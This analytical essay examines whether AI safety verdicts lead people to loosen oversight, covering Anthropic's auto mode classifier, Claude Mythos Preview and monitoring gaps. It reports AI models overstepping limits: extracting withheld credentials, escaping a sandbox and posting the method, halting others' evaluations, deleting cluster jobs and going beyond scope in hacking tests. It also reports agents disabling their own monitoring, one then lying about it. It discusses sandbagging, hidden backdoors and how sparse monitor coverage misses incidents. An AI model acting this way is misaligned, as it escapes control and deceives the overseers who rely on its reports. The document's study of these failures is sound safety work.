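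Programmers might do better than the testers when working on their own projects. They have their own databases to lose, they know the code better, and they know what they meant by the original request. Knowing what the request meant matters because, in most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. These differences could change the 13.6% considerably, but real users would have to be several times better at spotting dangerous commands to match the classifier.

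Outside firms tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and the classifier at first missed 12% of Apollo's synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% and also caught more of the attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack the agent by putting malicious instructions in material the agent read. None of the firm's 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But only 0.09% of such attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves.

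### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional. It reviewed sessions that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that allowed their data to be used. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Deleting rows from a company's live database, for example, scored 7 out of 10 for harm.

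Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained an action that scored at least 7 for harm and that the user had not explicitly requested. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other level of harm Anthropic tested.

The comparison uses real users' projects, so it avoids the main weakness of the experiment with paid testers. But the users chose their own mode. Those who chose auto mode may have had more experience, or may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. After August, the default also covered people who would not have chosen auto mode, and the May and June data provide little evidence about them.

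Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, auto mode could have the lower percentage and still have more sessions with serious harm overall. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions in each mode. If Anthropic's systems flag 100 of the manual sessions, about six of those contain serious harm. If they flag 300 of the auto mode sessions, about seven do. Ruling this out would require knowing what share of all sessions the systems flagged in each mode and how much harm they failed to flag.

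Anthropic designed, ran or commissioned all of these tests, and it had a commercial reason to want favourable results. It reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more finished code changes. But it was fairly open about the study designs. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small flaws in the method to explain, though the real-use comparison is less robust.

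### How much more use would cancel the gain

In the experiment, 910 dangerous commands got past the testers and 116 got past the classifier, so the break-even factor is 910/116, or about 7.8. Data from real sessions give a factor of 6.3/2.4, or about 2.6.

The 7.8 factor applies to each dangerous command, so exposure includes the number of sessions, the number of dangerous attempts in each session, and the damage each attempt can do. If all three double, exposure grows eightfold, which cancels the gain. The 2.6 factor applies to each flagged session, so it includes some of the extra exposure if auto mode sessions were already longer in May and June.

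Both factors are also averages, and the gain depends heavily on how well a person checked commands before. The table uses miss rates of 11% from the August experiment and 17% from the March test. The March test was much smaller and used an earlier version of the classifier, but its dangerous actions were real.

| Earlier checking | Commands missed before | Break-even factor at 11% | Break-even factor at 17% |
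|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Average tester | 86% | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| User who catches half | 50% | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| User who catches 90% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

A factor below 1 means harm increases even if use stays the same. A user who reliably caught 90% of dangerous commands would therefore be worse off with auto mode alone, which is consistent with Anthropic's warning in March. The experiment suggests such users are rare, but they may be concentrated where a mistake would do the most damage.

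### Has use grown by more than that?

In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. That number isn't comparable to the 7.8 figure, because removing permission requests lengthens the time between interruptions even if the agent does exactly the same work.

The 25% increase in finished code changes is closer to a measure of exposure. If dangerous attempts also rose by 25%, the increase would offset about 4% of the safety gain with a break-even factor of 7.8, and about 15% with a factor of 2.6. But early adopters of auto mode may have been more productive anyway, and finished changes don't count work that an agent did and then abandoned.

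Some individual users have probably increased their exposure far more. Vorwerck describes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who usually runs three or four sessions at once and left one agent working from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. Anthropic found that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. If someone running one session at a time for those 20 hours switched to four at once and added a seven-hour session five nights a week, their weekly agent work would rise from 20 to 115 hours. That is a factor of 5.75, above 2.6 but below 7.8.

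To settle the matter, Anthropic would have to count how many actions per user would have required approval, before and after the default changed, and estimate what the later count would have been without the change. Enterprise customers kept manual approval as their default for longer, so Anthropic could compare them with individual subscribers, much as researchers can compare American states that passed seat belt laws in different years. But the two groups differ in many other ways, so leaving a random group of new users in manual mode would give a more reliable answer.

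Anthropic would also have to find out whether each action had become more dangerous, for instance because users now let the agent work on live systems. The classifier's record of blocked actions can't show this on its own, since it leaves out everything the classifier missed. Auditing a random sample of all sessions would help estimate the missed harm, but the sample would have to be large. If one session in 1,000 contains serious harm, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten cases, but could easily contain seven or thirteen by chance.

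Finally, it matters how carefully people check the finished work. If programmers produce 25% more code changes and their colleagues spend the same total time reviewing them, each change gets 20% less review time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how well people oversee AI agents on the company's own systems. Similar figures for its customers would help answer the question about auto mode.

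### Looser oversight, or a better replacement

In *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (2026), the developer Kunal Ganglani argues that the new default loosened many teams' oversight without anyone on those teams deciding to loosen it. The customer accounts lend this some support. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours. The classifier took over the approvals, but it isn't designed to catch other problems that a person watching might notice, such as an agent misunderstanding the task or wasting money.

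Auto mode also reduces clarifying questions, a form of oversight that the August experiment didn't measure. Anthropic's documentation says that auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask them. Anthropic described such stops as an important form of oversight, and its February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users may well want fewer interruptions, but some of those questions would have prevented mistakes.

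The February study also shows that people were giving up manual approval before auto mode existed. Users with 750 sessions were about twice as likely as new users to let a session run without it. But they also interrupted the agent more, which Anthropic interprets as active monitoring.

Another possible explanation is that the people who stayed for 750 sessions wanted the agent to have more autonomy from the start. Anthropic points out that manual approval was the default, so some users may have been changing the settings to suit themselves, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Interruptions provide protection only while somebody is watching, so they provide none when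 an agent runs unattended overnight.

If users had already stopped checking, the new default may have replaced oversight that no longer worked. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let almost any command run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Auto mode suspends those broad rules, so Anthropic gave many of these users a check they didn't have before.

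Anthropic also notes that users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% it reported in March. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which is more informative. They seem to think harder about a few large decisions than about hundreds of small ones, so asking less often might lead them to check the remaining requests more carefully.

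Even experts who make the larger decisions may not provide much independent judgment. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, which the researchers had randomly assigned to favour particular options. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so going along with the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the result suggests that a person's final decision may change the outcome less than one would expect.

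For the average user, the evidence suggests that auto mode replaced oversight that had mostly failed. Manual approval would be safer only if the testers' results were wrong by a very large margin. For careful users, the change could easily reduce safety, and they now have to know when to switch auto mode off. Some do, such as Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and verifies each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes.

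### Beyond coding

The October extension applies the verdict to work that the published tests did not cover. Anthropic had already begun combining ordinary chat with Cowork, its agent for general office work, in September, according to *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026). Many users of these apps have never written a program.

When an agent works alone on software, its mistakes are relatively easy to catch and undo, because programmers can test code before using it and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. An agent in an office app may change a shared document or send an email, which nobody can reliably take back once someone has read it. In its February study, Anthropic also warned that people might move from approval to monitoring more slowly, or in a different way, where checking the agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

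Manual approval wouldn't necessarily be safer in the apps. Office workers may be even worse than programmers at judging permission requests, so the classifier could bring a larger improvement there. Anthropic says it used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across all its products. But the 7.8 and 2.6 figures don't apply to the apps, because both the users and the dangerous actions are different.

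Two of the experienced users in Vorwerck's article already don't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Zhou switches to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Office workers send such messages every day, so tests of auto mode in the Claude apps would need to measure how often it lets through a message that the user would not have sent.

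## Claude Mythos Preview: a better-behaved model given more freedom

A few months before Anthropic made auto mode the default, its staff had started giving a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, more freedom because it worked so well. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, largely because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model described it as the best-aligned model the company had released, by a significant margin. An *aligned* model behaves as its developers and users intend. Yet Anthropic also thought that Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released.

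Anthropic explained this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the experienced guide for harder climbs. Suppose a novice has an accident on one in 1,000 easy climbs, and an expert would have an accident on one in 10,000. If the expert leads climbs that are 50 times as dangerous, the expert has an accident on one in 200.

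A more capable model can be riskier for similar reasons. It can do more damage when it acts against its users' wishes, especially if it is good at hacking. It often solves problems in ways the average user finds hard to follow, so casual oversight catches less. And it usually does well working alone with powerful tools, which gives users a reason to watch it less closely. Anthropic's staff watched Mythos Preview less closely and often gave it wider permissions.

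Clients choose to go on a dangerous climb, but people harmed by a company's AI system may have had no say in how much freedom it got. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* instead compares these people to passengers on a flight.

### Capability and trust

In the formula H = n × a × (1 − c) × s, risk can rise for two separate reasons even as a, the number of dangerous attempts per session, falls. Greater capability can raise s, the harm from each attempt that gets through, even if nobody changes how they use the model. Greater trust can lead people to run more sessions, which raises n, and to check less, which lowers c, the share of attempts caught.

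In a hypothetical example, an older model attempts something dangerous in 1% of 1,000 sessions, reviewers miss 10% of the attempts, and each missed attempt does 1 unit of harm. A newer model makes such attempts a quarter as often. If it is also more capable, each missed attempt does twice as much harm. Under looser conditions, people run twice as many sessions and reviewers miss twice as large a share of the attempts.

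| Expected harm | Original conditions | Looser conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 | 4 |
| Newer model, equally capable | 0.25 | 1 |
| Newer model, more capable | 0.5 | 2 |

The looser conditions quadruple the harm in every row. If the newer model is no more capable, harm returns to its original level, and the offset share is 100%. If it is more capable, the break-even factor falls from 4 to 2, and the same loosening gives an offset share of 300%. If greater capability multiplied the harm per failure by more than four, the newer model would be riskier than the old one even if nobody gave it more freedom.

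In practice the two effects overlap, but a model that works in unfamiliar ways lowers c even if nobody trusts it more, and wider permissions raise s even if the model has no new skills.

People may give a model more freedom because they think it is unlikely to do harm or because they want it to do harder work. Only the first reason is a response to a safety verdict. The mountain guide is mostly an example of the second, since clients hire an expert for skill. Anthropic cited both reliability and alignment in explaining why staff used Mythos Preview so broadly, so it is unclear how much the alignment results mattered.

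### What went wrong inside Anthropic

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. Some seem to have depended on the model's skill. In several cases, it inspected the memory of running programs to obtain credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In a separate test, a simulated user asked the model to break out of an isolated computer, called a sandbox, and send a message to the researcher. It succeeded, though a less capable model would probably have failed to get out. It then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

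Other incidents needed little skill. A researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it stopped everyone's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another time, it posted internal technical material publicly against the user's wishes. Older models could probably have made the same mistakes with the same permissions. But sorting the incidents by skill is partly guesswork, because Anthropic described them only briefly and didn't state how closely anyone was watching or whether earlier models had the same access.

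Anthropic had tried to catch such problems beforehand. For the first time, it kept a model out of its internal coding agents for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. The team found no evidence of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead, and staff got access on 24 February. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that. Anthropic said the review missed it because it was rare, the automated tests didn't imitate very long sessions well, and the small group with early access couldn't try the full variety of work that staff would later give the model.

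This looks like a reflexive assessment, because a good result allowed staff to use the model in the conditions where it misbehaved. But Anthropic had let staff use earlier models without any such waiting period, so the review probably delayed wider use slightly, and staff might have used the model just as freely without it.

### A risk rating that depends on use

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the system card, treats the likelihood of serious harm as depending on both what a model can do and how people use it. It describes two situations. In one, models can't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people are heavily involved in reviewing their work, so serious harm is very unlikely. In the other, models routinely do significant technical work with very little oversight, much as senior employees do, and serious harm is more likely. How much more likely depends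 on how prone the models are to harmful behaviour and how well the company monitors them. Capability and oversight both differ between the two situations, so comparing them can't show how much each contributes to the risk.

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview heavily, both with and without frequent human involvement, and often for tasks lasting hours or a day. But they usually reviewed its work, and Anthropic didn't trust it with any critical part of the company's research without human review. Anthropic rated the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

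Anthropic counted this limited trust as a safeguard. One danger it considered was *sandbagging* on safety research, in which a model deliberately does poor work. It rated the model's apparent lack of any tendency to sandbag and the staff's habit of checking its work as moderate protections, and monitoring and the effects of training as weak ones. Anthropic expects the protection from limited trust to weaken as models become more reliable. The rating therefore depends partly on staff not trusting the model very much, and good results give them a reason to trust it more.

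The rating also depends on staff continuing to do similar work with the model. To test its methods, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs in code only after the model had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit missed this behaviour, but the company's monitoring detected it. Anthropic reasoned that if Mythos Preview had a similar flaw, the flaw would do no harm under current usage but might if staff adopted a new tool that triggered it.

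Anthropic concluded that a much more capable model with similar tendencies would probably be even riskier, so safeguards must improve faster as capability grows. Suppose each failure of a new model does twice as much harm and people use the model twice as much. The number of dangerous attempts that get through per session must then fall by three-quarters to keep expected harm the same. Anthropic saw an achievable path to significant improvement, but three days after publication it clarified that this applied only to failures like those it had found in Mythos Preview.

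### Access that had become routine

In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described how much access Claude models in general had gained. The company now routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier. Better training and safeguards had made failures less likely, and agents could now do work that once needed a person or a team, so restricting them meant giving up more of value. Meanwhile, the damage a failure could do kept growing with both capability and access.

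Anthropic's main remedy is to limit what an agent can reach, for example by running its code on an isolated virtual machine. This reduces the damage whether the danger comes from greater skill or greater trust. But Anthropic points out that tight limits also let people relax oversight, which makes any gap in those limits more dangerous. This resembles risk compensation on the roads.

Anthropic learned of one such gap in Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork could send data only to approved addresses, which included Anthropic's own servers. A malicious file could therefore get the agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account without leaving its perimeter. Anthropic has since fixed this.

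### Telling the two explanations apart

Anthropic could measure the effect of capability by giving an older and a newer model the same tasks, permissions and reviewers, and comparing the damage each does. Testing the same model under both the old and the new conditions would measure the effect of loosening them.

Anthropic has done part of the first comparison. In simulated production systems, Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time, less often than any earlier model tested. Researchers also took real coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had done something destructive, rewound each to just before that point, and let both models choose the next action. Mythos Preview chose destructive actions less often, but how much less depended heavily on which model's sessions were used.

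These results are good evidence that a fell. Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview's rare failures tended to have more dramatic consequences than those of less capable models, which suggests that s rose. But Anthropic didn't quantify the increase, so we can't tell from these results whether Mythos Preview would have been riskier than Opus 4.6 under identical conditions.

The evidence on n and c is thinner. Anthropic said the model was used more broadly and with less frequent human involvement, but didn't publish how many sessions staff ran or how many actions they reviewed. Its automated monitoring had improved since Opus 4.6, which may have made up for some of the lost human oversight. However, the main monitoring system reviews actions afterwards, so it can't stop an agent from deleting something.

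Even with those numbers, Anthropic would need to know why staff had loosened the conditions. It could delay telling some randomly chosen teams about good alignment results and see whether they gave the model less freedom than teams that already knew. If both groups gave it the same freedom, the model's usefulness would be the likelier reason. A less intrusive method would be to track permissions weekly and look for a jump when the results came out, though a new version given to staff at the same time could also cause a jump.

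Anthropic attributes the risk mainly to the model's greater capabilities and the new uses they make possible. This suggests usefulness mattered a great deal, and that staff might have given a model this capable much of the same freedom even if its alignment results had been no better than its predecessor's.

### Later Claude models

In June 2026, Anthropic gave many more people access to a model of Mythos Preview's class without a clear improvement in alignment. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to paying customers. Anthropic found that their level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8, whose alignment it had described as similar to Mythos Preview's. Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back largely because hackers might misuse it, so the wider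 release probably had more to do with safeguards against misuse than with trust in the model's own behaviour.

Claude Opus 5, from July, might allow a cleaner comparison. Anthropic found it better aligned than Mythos 5 on its automated behavioural audit, and it apparently isn't more capable. If staff gave Opus 5 more freedom than Mythos 5 for similar work, its better behaviour would be a likely reason. Anthropic could check its own records to see whether they did.

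Anthropic's risk ratings rose during 2026 even though its models did well on alignment tests. In February, it rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible", and in April it rated Mythos Preview's risk as higher than that of earlier models. By the release of Mythos 5.1, the rating had moved from "very low" to "low". Anthropic, citing its August 2026 Risk Report, attributed this last change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The change is therefore weak evidence that extra freedom had made the models more dangerous, because a company can become less certain about a risk even if its models and their use stay the same.

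## Safeguards that an assessment assumed and did not have

A safety assessment can also be wrong because the operating conditions it describes never existed. A company may declare its agents safe because it thinks software monitors all of their work, when the software monitors only half. That verdict is unsupported from the day the company issues it, whether or not anyone changes their behavior in response.

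After an accident, a safeguard that was missing all along can be hard to tell from one that managers switched off because the model had tested well. Only the second is a deployment response, since the verdict caused the gap. If the safeguard had been missing all along, assessors could have found the gap by checking whether it was running, but not by predicting how people would respond to the verdict.

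Anthropic disclosed several such failures in its second *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the period up to 15 July. A *risk report* is an AI company's periodic account of its models' risks and the safeguards it relies on.

### From "very low" to "low"

The August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. Incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made Anthropic less certain, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company said its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior staff apparently argued on both sides.

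Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises in the company's own tests. An outside partner had built the exercises, and the instructions stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic believed this too, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet.

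Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

In both sets of tests, the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. This is standard when measuring hacking skill and fairly safe if the model is isolated from real systems, but Anthropic's tests lacked that isolation.

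A setup error connected Anthropic's models to the internet, and AISI routinely allowed internet access in its cyber tests at the time, so a safety verdict about the models doesn't seem to have caused any of this. The missing isolation only partly explains the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

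### Incidents that nobody noticed

Anthropic found the first three of its own incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude look more closely at 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious.

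Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had agreed with Anthropic's rating of Opus 4.6. METR said its confidence was based partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. The January incident doesn't contradict that record, because it happened in a test. But it went unnoticed for about seven months, and a clean record is good evidence only if someone would have noticed an incident.

The blogger thezvi makes a similar objection to the August rating in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic argues, roughly, that a model attempting something catastrophic would have to think about it so much that monitoring would catch it at least once. thezvi doubts this because Anthropic did not notice that its models were on the internet until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

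This objection is stronger against how little the monitor read than against its accuracy. According to a summary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the incidents happened in a type of traffic of which the monitor read only 0.2%. If there were four bad transcripts in that traffic, the monitor might have recognized all of them if it had read them, but with random sampling the chance of it reading even one was about 0.8%.

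### The agents that deleted jobs

Anthropic learned of another failure only because it did visible damage. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover this employee's use of AI, and nobody was logging it. The agent started other agents to help, and one of them deleted many jobs, the programs people had set running on the cluster.

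Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record. It has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident. Its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

Deleted jobs are easy to notice, but Anthropic might never have found out if an unmonitored agent had quietly changed the result of an experiment. There may therefore have been more incidents than it knows about.

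Gaps in coverage lower c, the share of dangerous attempts that oversight catches. That share equals the fraction of dangerous attempts that occur in work the monitor reads, multiplied by the monitor's catch rate on that work. The table is based on an assumed catch rate of 90%.

| Share of dangerous attempts in monitored work | Caught | Missed | Harm compared with full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
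| 100% | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| 50% | 45% | 55% | 5.5 times |
| 20% | 18% | 82% | 8.2 times |

Anthropic's more thorough monitor reads roughly half of the text that passes through its agent tools, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. That would put it in the middle row if dangerous attempts were spread evenly, but they may not be. If the unmonitored work includes the most sensitive clusters, the bottom row could be a closer match, and each missed attempt could also do more damage. A company that tested its monitor only on transcripts the monitor had read would get 90% in every row.

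A safety verdict might have contributed to the deletions by making the employee more willing to hand an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive system. The agent's usefulness or a close deadline could have had the same effect. The gap in monitoring would be a deployment response if Anthropic had exempted some staff because its models had behaved well, but not if it had never got around to including them. The evidence needed to settle either question is missing.

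### Eleven months without filters

In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers that block help with building biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models to provide feedback. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic considers much of that vetting inadequate. The fault also stopped the classifiers from recording what they would have blocked, which removed the most obvious way to discover the fault.

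Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from exercises in which people tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

This is fairly good evidence that nobody used the gap to build a weapon. The 378 transcripts show that Sonnet 5 could recognize at least some dangerous conversations, although they can't show how many it missed. Anthropic also points out that most conversations were short, and getting serious help with a weapon would probably take many long ones.

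Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms in its February risk report. It has now revised the report's rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

The gap opened nine months before the February verdict, so the verdict can't have caused it, but the assessment missed it. If the contractors' traffic was steady at about 12 million exchanges a month, finding the gap in February instead of April would have kept about 24 million exchanges from running without filters. The "very low" rating may have given staff less reason to look for gaps, but there is no evidence that it did.

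Anthropic's earlier judgment that the models were safe to release is a better candidate for a verdict that changed the conditions it relied on. Anthropic released the models in May 2025 on the understanding that classifiers would guard them, and contractors then used them without classifiers. But contractors produce feedback that companies use to train models, so they would presumably have had access even if Anthropic had not judged the models safe to release.

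Also in April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, again without the biological classifiers. Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

As thezvi acknowledges, Anthropic didn't have to disclose much of this. Anthropic says it made the disclosure partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gaps. Comparing companies by the number of failures they disclose would therefore be unfair to those that look hardest for them. Anthropic also concludes that finding this problem makes it more likely that others remain undiscovered.

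### When the verdict rests on inability

Even with safeguards missing in so many places, the risk could still be low if the models weren't capable of causing a catastrophe. METR reached roughly this conclusion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

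After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mythos 5 had made a related criticism when Anthropic asked it to review a draft using internal documents, writing that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A Claude model is not an impartial judge of Anthropic, but its criticism is more believable than praise would be.

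Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its argument was coherent but couldn't inspect the safeguards. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing.

If a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even with nobody watching, managers can remove every reviewer and the safety verdict stays true. This is a big advantage of arguing from inability, but the verdict can become false when the company builds a better model or gives the same model better tools.

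It can also become false quickly. Suppose that causing serious harm takes ten difficult steps, and that a model attempting it has the same chance of completing each step. The last two columns show how often the attempt succeeds if monitoring misses 10% of attempts, as the company believes, or 55%, as in the earlier example of half coverage.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all ten | Succeeds if monitoring misses 10% | Succeeds if monitoring misses 55% |
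|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 80% | 11% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| 90% | 35% | 3.5% | 19% |

In the first row, the gap in the monitoring hardly matters, and the company can truthfully call the risk very low without knowing about it. If the next model completes each step 80% of the time instead of 50%, its chance of completing all ten rises about 110-fold, and the company then needs the monitoring it thought it had. Real steps aren't equally hard or independent, and a single step that the model can't do at all would keep the risk at zero. But the example shows why a run of safe models is poor evidence that the safeguards work.

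Monitoring may also depend on models being bad at hiding what they do. The first claim in Anthropic's argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to do harm while hiding it. As thezvi describes the evidence, the models are bad at complicated reasoning that they don't write down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. Anthropic accepts that several of its other claims would fail if this one did. A model that got better at hiding would therefore be both more capable of harm and harder to catch.

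thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that the evidence comes from tests. A model with strong covert capabilities might recognize a test and hide them. Anthropic lists both possibilities among the limitations of its assessment, namely that models may be better at hiding, and aware of tests more often, than it believes.

### Noticing when inability ends

Companies also need tests that are hard enough to show when a model has become capable. Anthropic's clearest evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research no longer register improvements because the models already do so well on them.

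In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for this review, which makes the finding more informative than a judgment based on the report alone.

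Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic meanwhile had an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5 and that it didn't plan to release. The August assessment covers this model, but the same question will arise for each later model.

Declaring a model safe because it can't do serious harm can also change the conditions that made it safe. A company that reaches this verdict may let its models do more of its research, which could bring the next, more capable model sooner. Claude now writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's products, and Anthropic estimates that its research is significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast. If research ran 1.5 times as fast and capabilities kept pace, an ability that would have taken a year to appear would take eight months.

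Both assumptions are doubtful. Faster coding doesn't help much if researchers are waiting for computing power, and Anthropic might have used Claude just as heavily even if the risk rating had been higher, because Claude is useful. This is still the most plausible way that judging an AI system incapable of something could cause that judgment to stop being true.

### Agents that weaken their own monitoring

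An agent with enough access can change its own oversight, which the formula treats as something people decide on. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be a "benign" case of an agent trying too hard to finish its task, but had no satisfying explanation.

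When agents switch off their own monitoring, an assessment can't treat their behaviour and their oversight as separate, even if they meant no harm. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of dangerous attempts, and an agent switches it off in 1% of sessions. If dangerous attempts are spread evenly across sessions, the catch rate falls only to about 89%. If half of them happen in the sessions where the monitor is off, it falls to 45%.

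The agents changed their own operating conditions, which is different from people relaxing oversight after good test results. The cases would be reflexive only if OpenAI had given the agents that much access because earlier tests had gone well, and evidence for that is missing. OpenAI did at least publish the cases, which gave other companies a reason to check whether their own agents can reach the systems that monitor them.

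### What testing a model can't show

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Google DeepMind has made one, arguing that a model lacks the abilities it would need for *scheming*, or secretly working against the people in charge of it. An external review in 2026 objected that testing a product can't show that its maker will maintain oversight.

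A test in February can show that a model fails to get past a particular monitor, but not that the monitor will still be running in June or that anybody will read its alerts. Both depend on budgets, staff and what the company decides when it is in a hurry.

Even if Anthropic's biological classifiers had performed perfectly in every test, the results would not have shown that the classifiers weren't running on the contractor platforms. To find that gap, somebody had to list every place where people could use the models and check each one.

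FEMA's levee accreditation deals with the same problem by requiring proper maintenance as well as a sound levee. An AI company could show that it maintains its safeguards with records of which systems its monitors covered, how often the monitors stopped working and how quickly staff dealt with alerts. Most of those records are private. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to help oversee the company, can now demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August report.

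## What the cases share and when the response cancels the gain

A safety verdict was wrong before anyone had responded to it because Anthropic's filters were missing. In most of the other cases people did respond, but how much they responded varied widely. The table compares the cases using the terms of the harm formula: sessions (n), dangerous attempts per session (a), the share of attempts caught (c) and the harm from each missed attempt (s). The cases outside AI have rough equivalents, such as crashes per trip for a.

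| Verdict or safety measure | Who responded | Term that moved | How fast | Offset share | Was the verdict shown to be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated trade-off between inflation and unemployment | Firms and workers | Expectations, outside the formula | Up to about three years | Unknown | Disputed |
| Seat belt laws | Drivers, if anyone | a, if any | No clear response after four years | About 0% | No clear response to explain |
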